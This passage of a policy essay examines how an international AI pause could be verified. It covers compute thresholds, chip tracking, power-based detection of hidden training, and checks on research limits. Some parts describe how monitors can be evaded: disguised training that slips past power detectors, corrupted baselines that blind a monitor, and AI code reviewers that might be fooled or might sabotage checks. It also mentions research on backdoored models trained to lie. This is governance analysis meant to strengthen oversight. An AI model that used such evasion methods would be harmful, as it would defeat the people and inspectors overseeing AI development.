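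Researchers might train a small model to behave well until it sees a certain phrase and then lie, to test whether safety training removes the habit. An inspector who found the training data would be alarmed, but the model adds nothing to frontier capability. Requiring a license for such work would be a mistake, because universities can do it cheaply on open models.

Misuse classifiers are the easiest case. A classifier is a separate model that flags dangerous requests and answers, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. Its main benefit to capability is commercial, since a good classifier lets a company release a stronger model sooner, but this matters little while the company can't train one.

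Finding vulnerabilities passes four of the tests because it doesn't improve any model. But it is the only case whose results someone could use to do serious damage the same day. That danger is misuse, which tests for capability research don't measure. Anthropic dealt with it by giving only vetted organisations access to Mythos Preview, but this approach can easily leave out volunteers who maintain important software.

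The method test fails for AI agents because their entire task is to invent methods. The effect of their work depends on which benchmark they are told to improve. Licensing has to apply to the computing facility and the assignment, since the worker is a program that anyone with its weights can copy. Barnett and colleagues suggest adding a ban on algorithmic research to the specifications for model behavior, and consider this technically ready. But if alignment research were exempt, the model would have to decide whether each request qualified.

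One advantage of using agents is that, as Scher observes, monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. A laboratory could keep a full record of every experiment its agents ran, which no human team would accept. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the research would succeed, because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment or too untrustworthy to be given the job.

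Decentralised training spreads one training run over many small clusters far apart. According to the institute, training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could install slow connections that permit inference and prevent training. Better decentralised training would defeat this check, and inspectors can't tell whether their limit still works unless they know how good the methods have become. Researchers could find out by training a model over slow connections and measuring the result, but a cheat could learn from the same experiment how to get around the limit. The effect test misses this danger because the experiment need not make any model more capable.

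### Which tests to combine

A regulator can best sort the cases by first asking whether the work changes a general-purpose model or the way developers train one. Most interpretability research, vulnerability research and work on misuse classifiers does neither, and could go ahead with controls on who may use the strongest models. Work that does change such a model needs a compute limit and, above a small size, a monitored facility. The list of approved techniques is more useful for speeding up approval than for ruling out unlisted methods. Projects that use only listed techniques could start at once, while new methods would wait for a review.

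A project's effect on general capability should then be forecast before it starts and measured afterwards. If a safety method raises general capability, its results can be contained as Article IX describes. The measurement needs several benchmarks and many models, or it will produce chance results like the 0.85 that became 0.16. The stated purpose is still worth recording, because a reviewer can compare it with what the researchers went on to do.

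This combination still involves a trade-off over small experiments. A limit high enough to let a university study flawed models without permission would also allow about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A lower limit would block more of those innovations, but it would also require licences for ordinary academic work. The higher limit is acceptable if the pause is short.

No combination of restrictions settles whether to allow research on decentralised training. If a government confines the research to a few inspectors, their findings may leak. If it bans the research, its inspectors may be relying on a limit that no longer works. Which risk is worse depends on how advanced secret work elsewhere already is, and the government could only guess at that. Full records might be enough to justify letting AI agents do alignment research on small models, though that decision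 is closer.

New alignment training methods are the other unsettled case. RLHF would have passed this combination in 2017, when it was a small experiment on simulated robots. In 2022 it produced a model that did slightly worse on standard benchmarks but that people much preferred to use, and the reviewers would have had to decide whether that counted as capability.

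## How chips and training runs can be monitored

A limit on training compute only works if inspectors can find the chips and determine what they are being used for. This is feasible for very large runs because they need so much hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In real training it might reach 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s. They would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices and draw about 29 megawatts, as much as a small town.

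Few companies can supply such hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

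Monitoring hardware involves three problems: keeping track of new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used for forbidden work. The search for hidden chips will probably fail first as violations come to require less hardware. How soon it fails depends on where a treaty sets its limits.

### What the draft treaty's limits mean in practice

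*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, sets these limits:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must report the code, the data and the expected compute beforehand, and may use only approved techniques.
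- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so the last rule treats different makes of chip alike. A "training run" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit.

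The 16-chip rule is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. The institute's figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes that the chips work at 50% of their peak and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Inspectors would be wise to plan for the shorter times.

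At the slower rate, larger clusters would take the following times:

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years | Practically invisible |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | 800 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
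| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years | Satellites can usually find it, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Hard to hide |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times are calculated by simple division. A hidden site of 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out reliably, could exceed the 10^24 limit in a month. Two of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10^27, which is much easier to enforce because even 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to reach it. But that limit would also allow far more capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit between these two, at 10^25.

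Better algorithms would weaken any of these limits over time. The institute cites an estimate that, after two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the compute limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Finding out when that happens requires testing models. The draft treaty likewise provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that its technical body can adjust the limits. If a pause stopped evaluation, inspectors would be enforcing a compute limit without knowing what a model trained with that much compute could do.

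### Tracking, finding and gathering the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processors, then packaging, testing and assembly, until each chip reaches a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic industry complicates monitoring, but there are still few factories. Barnett and colleagues give their highest grade for readiness to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

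The draft also allows a cap on yearly chip production. With a cap, there would be fewer chips to track, and the response window in Gan's model would shrink more slowly.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know which buildings hold the chips. Epoch had identified sites holding only about 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

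Satellite images can help identify data centres as small as about 10 megawatts, because a data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smaller data centres. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

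Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that determined concealment could hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The draft treaty would require countries to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably detect. The institute concedes that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. It would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, police investigations and whistleblowers to find those. A cluster of 1,000 chips costs about $31 million, so buying one should leave a trail of invoices unless a government helps to hide the purchase.

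Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and gather them in declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep its private owner, while the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Universities and small safety groups could keep working, but only by connecting remotely to a building that inspectors control.

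The treaty's technical body would have to approve any later move of the chips, with at least 14 days' notice, and countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of this kind of consolidation as medium and the readiness of visits to count the chips as high.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need ways to tell what the chips are running (chip-use verification). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Each layer would be enough on its own if it worked fully, and the others could compensate if it failed. The first three rely on observing the machines, and the other three rely on people.

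| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical and security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device both sides trust records the data passing between chips | Research stage |
| Sensors outside the chip | Meters measure power or current, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Promising tests on one chip and on simulated data |
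| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to start; success depends on how loyal the violators' staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and intercepts | Already in use; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. They expect that cheats could get round the other three layers until engineers make much more progress. They designed the system for thousands of chips running for months, and meant it to leave smaller work alone. The draft treaty's 16-chip rule therefore requires much finer monitoring than the best-known account of verification was meant to provide.

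#### Measuring electricity

Progress since then has been clearest in sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes using a probe on a chip's power cable to check the operator's declaration that the chip is only idle or doing inference. Kimpson first recorded the current while an Nvidia H200 did only the declared work. Software trained on those recordings then raised an alarm at anything different. It therefore needed no examples of cheating, unlike two earlier systems that learned from labelled examples of training and inference. Those systems were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but in the worst case they caught only 43% of a kind of disguised training absent from their examples.

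Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of inference, typically within three seconds. During 8.8 hours without hidden training, it raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on an alarm. The test used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any frontier model.

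The method depends on a first recording that is complete and contains no hidden training. When Kimpson left the chip's idle state out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Hidden training in the recording was worse, because the monitor could then miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip while they make the recording.

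A power meter on a whole building is easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the pattern of power use that a large training run produces. In each training step, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can detect the training cycle, even when its timing drifts.

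In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise tested escaped a full day's monitoring 13% of the time, but it raised the compute needed for the same result in small-scale training by 93% to 267%. Over a full day the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, so a treaty with 1,000 monitored sites could expect about one false alarm a day, which is manageable. All of these readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real one.

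#### Repeating the declared work

Electricity use can show that a chip is training a model, but it reveals little about the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that a developer prove which data, and how much compute, produced a finished model. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it can't later choose them to support a false claim. Inspectors can also test a saved copy of the model on data the developer claims to have just used. Models tend to do unusually well for a while on examples they have just seen, so if the copy doesn't, the claim is probably false. In tests, these methods caught a wide variety of false proofs, including every known attack on an earlier scheme of this kind.

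A proof of this kind covers only the model the developer declares. To rule out a second, secret model on the same chips, inspectors have to add up the compute used in all the declared work and compare the total with what the site could have done in that time. Baker and colleagues combine these two checks in their sensor layer. They list several unsolved problems, including how to recognise code and data written to mislead the checks and how to estimate the power a given job should use. Inspectors would also need a small cluster, trusted by both countries, to rerun samples of the work.

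Network taps would similarly check the data entering and leaving a cluster against its declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how an operator could prove that no undeclared work ran. It does not cover which work a treaty should allow or whether the declared work complies with the rules.

#### Controls inside the chip

Chips that kept a trustworthy record of their own activity would simplify much of this monitoring. The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that mechanisms strong enough for rival states would take two to five years to develop. As of late 2025, it reported no known significant progress and still gave two to five more years as the best estimate. Fitting these mechanisms to existing chips or producing new chips with them would then take more time.

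*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes related work on circuits that slow a chip down when someone sends an authorised signal. In simulations, restricting parts of the chip's memory system cut inference speed by up to 80%. The circuits are meant to restrain a dangerous model while people investigate it, so they would not show an inspector what the chip was doing. The paper describes most earlier proposals for enforcing rules through hardware as policy ideas that nobody can yet build.

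Barnett and colleagues also give their lowest readiness grade to on-chip controls and their highest to monitoring or restricting workloads at the data-centre level. The high grade is fair for cutting power or limiting the connections between chips, but it seems too generous for telling different kinds of workload apart, since the best evidence for that in 2026 came from a single chip and a simulation.

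If inspectors can't be sure what chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the operator to power them down. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same option when they conclude that governments can already keep monitored chips under control. They are right as far as stopping dangerous training is concerned, but alignment researchers and evaluators also lose the use of every chip that is switched off. Better verification can therefore allow more defensive work to continue during a pause.

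### Once some training is allowed

If a pause permits only inference on existing models, inspectors mainly need to distinguish training from inference. Any sign of training would indicate a violation, so they don't need to know what the training was for. Slow connections between the chips would be a second safeguard, because they hinder large-scale training but not inference.

Even then, inspectors would not know what the inference was for, and the chips could be running agents that look for better training methods. In August 2025 the institute thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter much. METR later found that AI help accounted for much of Anthropic's faster progress, which makes that view look out of date.

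If a pause allows small training runs, inspectors have to distinguish them from large, banned ones. A safety laboratory with 100 H100s could run about 125 experiments of just under 10^22 FLOP each in a year, none of which would need approval under the draft treaty. The same chips could complete one banned run of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months. The building, the number of chips and the electricity bill would be much the same, so inspectors would have to establish how the training divides into separate runs, which model each run started from, and what happened to the result.

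| What the pause permits | What inspectors have to establish | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI chips | The chips are off | Cameras and power meters |
| Inference only | No training takes place | Current and power measurements, slow connections |
| Fine-tuning for evaluations | Each run is small and starts from a declared model | Compute totals, saved copies of the model |
| Small safety runs | Separate runs are really separate and use permitted methods | Code, data and repeated samples of the work |
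| Reinforcement learning | How much compute goes into attempts and updates, and what the training rewards | All of the above, plus the tasks and the grader |

The electricity methods are much less useful in the lower half of the table. Kimpson's monitor works because the declared work never includes training. If a laboratory is allowed to fine-tune models, inspectors have to include fine-tuning in the first recording, so the monitor learns to treat some training as normal. It might still distinguish permitted fine-tuning from a larger forbidden run, but Kimpson's main result does not show that it can. His test with a corrupted recording gives reason to doubt it, because a monitor that learned from a recording containing training then failed to detect training.

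The building-level meter has a similar limit, because Kimpson and colleagues say it detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. They model fine-tuning with the same kind of cycle, somewhat slower but within an overlapping range. Their simulated data centre has eight small training and fine-tuning runs in the background, which together get a tenth of its peak AI power. The method may therefore suit a site where permitted training is a small part of the work, but a site devoted to alignment experiments would produce the same kind of cycle all day for legitimate reasons.

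Proofs about training data suit this task better because they show what a run did as well as that it happened. They also expose more of the developer's work. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty requires the developer to report all the training code and data, though inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices from the site. An American laboratory testing a new alignment method at that scale would have to show it to Chinese inspectors, who could refuse permission for the run. Some developers would prefer smaller experiments that avoid this, even when a larger one would answer the question better.

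Much defensive work would fit below that level. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, 10^22 FLOP is enough to fine-tune a 100-billion-weight model on about 17 billion tokens. When Claude Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of a half-finished Opus model, its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than the threshold would allow. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a large cluster was running only such small jobs.

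### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes even the basic distinction between training and inference harder to monitor. The model attempts tasks through ordinary inference, and its weights change only after a grader has scored the attempts. An evaluator also gives a model tasks and scores its answers, so a permitted evaluation and a training run look alike for much of the time.

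Inference's share of the operations depends on how many of the generated attempts the developer uses for training. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so inference accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every attempt. If only one attempt in ten is useful for training, the developer generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, and inference accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%. Generation can take an even larger share of the time, because chips producing text one token at a time often have to wait for data from memory.

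In reinforcement learning, a laboratory may run the model's attempts at tasks on one group of chips and the weight updates on another. A meter on the first group would correctly register inference, even though the work was part of a training run. To recognize it as training, inspectors would need to know whether the weights on those chips were changing. If the rules allow only inference, they could compare digital fingerprints of the weights from week to week. If the rules allow some reinforcement learning, the weights will change for legitimate reasons, so inspectors would have to look at the tasks and the grader to see what the model is learning.

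*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". It says current methods can separate the two only while their computing patterns remain different. It also finds that nobody has yet produced a full framework for governing inference compute.

The limits also need a clearer definition. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but it is unclear whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the total. In the example where one attempt in ten is useful, counting only the updates would let a developer use more than four times as much compute before reaching the 10^23 limit for existing models. Counting everything would be safer and match what a power meter measures, but it would also use up the allowance of an alignment team whose experiments need many attempts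 and very little training.

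## How limits on research can be verified

The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. That is too few to train a frontier model, but enough for many experiments on how to train one better. An inspector who found such a cluster would learn little from its electricity meter, because a banned experiment and a permitted one can use the same chips for the same few hours. The experiments differ in the idea being tested, which may exist only as a few lines of code or in someone's memory.

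### How much hardware a new idea needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute used to train every model in its experiments, and added up the estimates. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware.

Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 algorithmic improvements, as would a total of about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine of the 36 required almost no training because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these nine needed many chips to test. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

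The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. But researchers with plenty of chips probably used more than they needed. The compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, far above the 16-chip limit. The experiments cover only pretraining, so they are not direct evidence about post-training.

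Some of the most valuable algorithmic improvements deliver their full benefit only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

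The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 350 times at 2023 compute levels. They suggest that a limit on compute would therefore make such improvements harder to discover as well as to use. Their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation.

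*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because developers were building ever larger ones. It therefore leaves open what researchers would find if they had to work at small scale. Experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) confirmed that some methods do help small models.

The transformer's history suggests that a compute limit would do little to prevent algorithmic discoveries. Barnett estimates that all the training in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in little more than a day. The inventors could see that the transformer worked, but not how much it would improve a model thousands of times larger.

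### Who might break the rules

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's June 2026 paper, considers three kinds of violator. The most dangerous is a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. Established developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek are highly capable too, but they generally obey the law and inspectors know where they are. Rogue academics and small groups have fewer resources and would probably progress slowly, unless they found a fundamentally new approach.

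A ban on frontier research would stop many people even without inspections, because most researchers and investors want their work to be legal. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The ban would deter state projects least, because the government responsible for punishing the researchers would also be their employer.

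Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying compliance, in four groups. Five of the mechanisms are preventive measures, which he does not regard as verification in the usual sense. The last column of the table below is a judgement about how each group would affect a permitted safety programme.

| Group | Number | Examples | Effect on permitted safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small, apart from interviews and surveillance of staff |
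| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, registration of plans, publication review | Large, because safety laboratories often do similar work to capability teams |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of inference, lists of approved models | Moderate to large, depending on how the rules treat new methods and untested models |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of models that can do AI research | Could take away the AI agents that safety researchers use |

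The safety laboratory would face heavier monitoring than most companies even if it had never broken a rule. Scher classes some organisations as high-risk partly because their legitimate work resembles banned work, and the laboratory's retraining of models to make them honest clearly does.

### Finding secret projects

Whistleblower programmes are among the cheapest mechanisms and could start soon. Governments would set up secure and anonymous channels, protect people who used them, and pay for useful reports. Scher bases this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project is unlikely to pay a fine, so a treaty body would need its own money for rewards. It would also have to offer asylum to informants from such a project and their families.

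Verifiers can easily use human sources alongside a safety programme. The programme's staff would make good informants, because they know what capability research looks like and someone recruiting for a secret project might well approach them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as feasible in less than a year. It says they can add confidence that no secret project exists, though this falls short of proof.

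Interviews would help verify limits on research because few people have the necessary skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are probably critical to frontier development. Inspectors could ask researchers what they had done since the ban, with an official from the researchers' own country present to prevent misconduct.

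The draft treaty would also let inspectors track researchers' jobs. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. A well-funded safety programme could similarly give capability researchers a legal use for their skills, and inspectors would have a better idea of where they were.

### Monitoring known laboratories and their chips

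Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI laboratory would have a harder job, because changes to a training method are less visible than changes to a reactor. The auditor would need to understand the research well enough to recognise a disguised capability project, and few people outside the industry can do that. A competent auditor could help a safety team by answering questions about borderline work before it became a violation.

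AI-assisted code review would cover more work than a person could read. A model would examine a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Scher notes that inspectors would have to confirm that all relevant code was reviewed. They would also have to trust the model not to miss violations, be fooled by deceptive code or sabotage the check. For a safety team, the main problem would be false alarms, because safety work, like the restricted research, often involves new methods.

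Evaluating models can be a way to verify limits on research. If training compute isn't supposed to grow and methods aren't supposed to improve, a model that performs much better than expected is a reason to investigate. Scher thinks this would be most useful where inspectors have little other access.

Chip inspectors could also check the methods used in large training runs. A secret team might develop a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, then want to use it on a large monitored one. Inspectors would require the training code and look for methods that were both new and relevant to frontier AI. This would not catch the original research, but it would stop the team from using the result on most of the world's largest clusters. A country could still save its secret findings until it left the agreement and use them then.

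A check that requires approval for new methods could hold up alignment research. Software that scans inference for banned research would also hold it up, because a safety researcher's request for a training script looks much like a capability researcher's. A rule restricting chips to approved models could stop evaluators from running the unfamiliar models they most need to test, unless it made an exception for secure testing sites.

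The non-proliferation group aims to keep models that can automate AI research from being built or spreading. To prevent their development, Scher suggests measures such as limiting programming code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. This approach comes late, since Claude Opus 4.8 had already worked as an automated alignment researcher by 2026. Securing the weights of such models is still worthwhile, and a safety laboratory that holds them would need strong protection against theft.

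### A monitored safety laboratory

Suppose a declared laboratory does interpretability and evaluation with 100 H100 chips in a monitored facility. For its first project, it plans to train small networks that translate an existing model's internal activity into concepts people can read. For its second, it plans to fine-tune a copy of that model to reveal how well the model can attack computers.

To register its work, the laboratory files a plan that names the models, methods and expected compute. An automated system might approve the interpretability project immediately and send the evaluation to a human reviewer, because its fine-tuning is meant to raise the model's score. The reviewer could allow it on condition that the laboratory deletes the fine-tuned copy afterwards.

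According to Scher, registering research plans with an authority mainly prevents accidental violations. It also leaves violators with fewer excuses, because if a violation occurs, either the authority misjudged the plan or the researchers departed from it. But researchers change their plans as they learn, and if every change needed new approval, they would soon start writing vague plans.

**Code review.** Three months later, an interpretability researcher notices that some parts of the model contribute almost nothing. She writes a script that trains a small model without those parts, and the small model reaches the same performance with a third less compute. The reviewing model flags the script as a possible advance in training.

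An inspector agrees, and the laboratory seals the code and reports it through the treaty's channel for inadvertent discoveries. The researcher can go back to interpretability research, but she still knows what she found. If the software also flagged 1% of harmless changes by mistake, a laboratory making 400 changes a week would have to review about four false alarms. That is a reasonable burden for one laboratory, but a large company could have hundreds.

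**Compute logs.** At 40% of their peak speed, 100 H100s perform about 10^23 operations in a month. Inspectors compare this total with the registered projects and ask to see the records of selected jobs. The laboratory could also keep a digitally signed record of its code, so it can't rewrite the history.

An unexplained 1% of the month's compute would be about 10^21 FLOP, which, judging by Barnett's figures, is enough to develop about half of the improvements he studied. A busy laboratory's compute is unlikely to be accounted for to within 1%. An attempt to test the researcher's discovery on a large model would probably show up in the logs, but the small experiment that produced it could easily go unnoticed.

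**Publication review.** A laboratory submits an interpretability paper to reviewers before publishing it. If the paper reveals a cheaper training method, the reviewers can remove it, but a skilled reader might work it out from the remaining results. The reviewers would also miss some uses of the research that nobody could foresee, as when Anthropic's work on induction heads helped a Stanford team design a new architecture. Holding back every paper that might help in this way would delay most interpretability research and keep safety findings from other laboratories that need them.

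In the United States, a compulsory version of this review would face a serious legal obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research to prevent its publication would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

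The law in related cases is not fully settled. In the 1990s a court found that a licensing rule unlawfully restrained an academic, Daniel Bernstein, from publishing an encryption program, but the case set no binding precedent. The Atomic Energy Act treats information on nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even when a private person produces it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Mark and Scher think the Act offers a reasonable model for AI research. But a judge would first have to accept that the danger is immediate, which is difficult to show for a paper whose effects may take years to appear.

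### Secret data centres and automated research

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Registration and code review cannot cover a laboratory that inspectors don't know exists. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, roughly a million AI chips are unaccounted for, enough for 125,000 clusters of eight. Nearly all of those chips may be doing ordinary work, but inspectors could not visit every place that might hold a few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programmes to find sites that other methods miss.

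Secret research is currently easier to detect because it needs human experts, who have colleagues and employment records and might talk. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. A few trusted people could run it, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer experts whose absence intelligence agencies could notice.

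Automation would help inspectors at declared laboratories because AI agents are easier to monitor than people. A safety programme that relied on agents might therefore be easier to exempt from research limits. But monitoring these agents gives no assurance about secret projects elsewhere, and stolen copies of the programme's models could make those projects more productive too. Scher remains uncertain how easy research restrictions would be to verify. His case for acting early is strong, since human sources are most useful while research still needs many people.

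### Surveillance and suppression

A government with these powers could use them against people who pose no danger. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks of sensitive information and the suppression of legitimate research. Some of the measures he considers would be intrusive even if a government used them honestly. They include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices that ban personal devices, and lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. A government could also call a critic's work restricted research, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim if the evidence was secret.

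Severe penalties would make unclear rules more harmful. The draft treaty suggests that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, yet it leaves officials to draw the boundary between controlled and banned research. A cautious alignment researcher might avoid permitted work that too closely resembled banned work. In biology, the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and *Pathogen Security* reports a similar concern that such rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

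The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that governments could abuse its proposed treaty, but argues that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. People who think superintelligence is near will find this more persuasive than those who don't. Even if the institute is right, the treaty would still need safeguards against abuse. The institute proposes narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency.

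Limiting inspectors' powers is the most useful of these safeguards for a safety laboratory. Inspectors could see its code and compute records but not employees' private messages, and software could pass on only suspected violations. Control by several countries might stop one government from inventing an accusation, but at first the treaty's governing council would have only the United States and China as members. To preserve the agreement, each might overlook how the other treats its own researchers.

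Transparency is harder to reconcile with the rest of the design. Inspection reports would go to the council, with sensitive information kept confidential as far as possible. The draft treaty suggests protecting that information with practices borrowed from intelligence agencies, including a rule that can stop one government from sharing another's information, even with oversight bodies. An accused researcher might then be unable to see or challenge the evidence. An independent court with access to the full file would be a better safeguard, and could also hear appeals from laboratories that had lost permission to do safety research.

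## How weapons treaties and research moratoria treat defence and inspection

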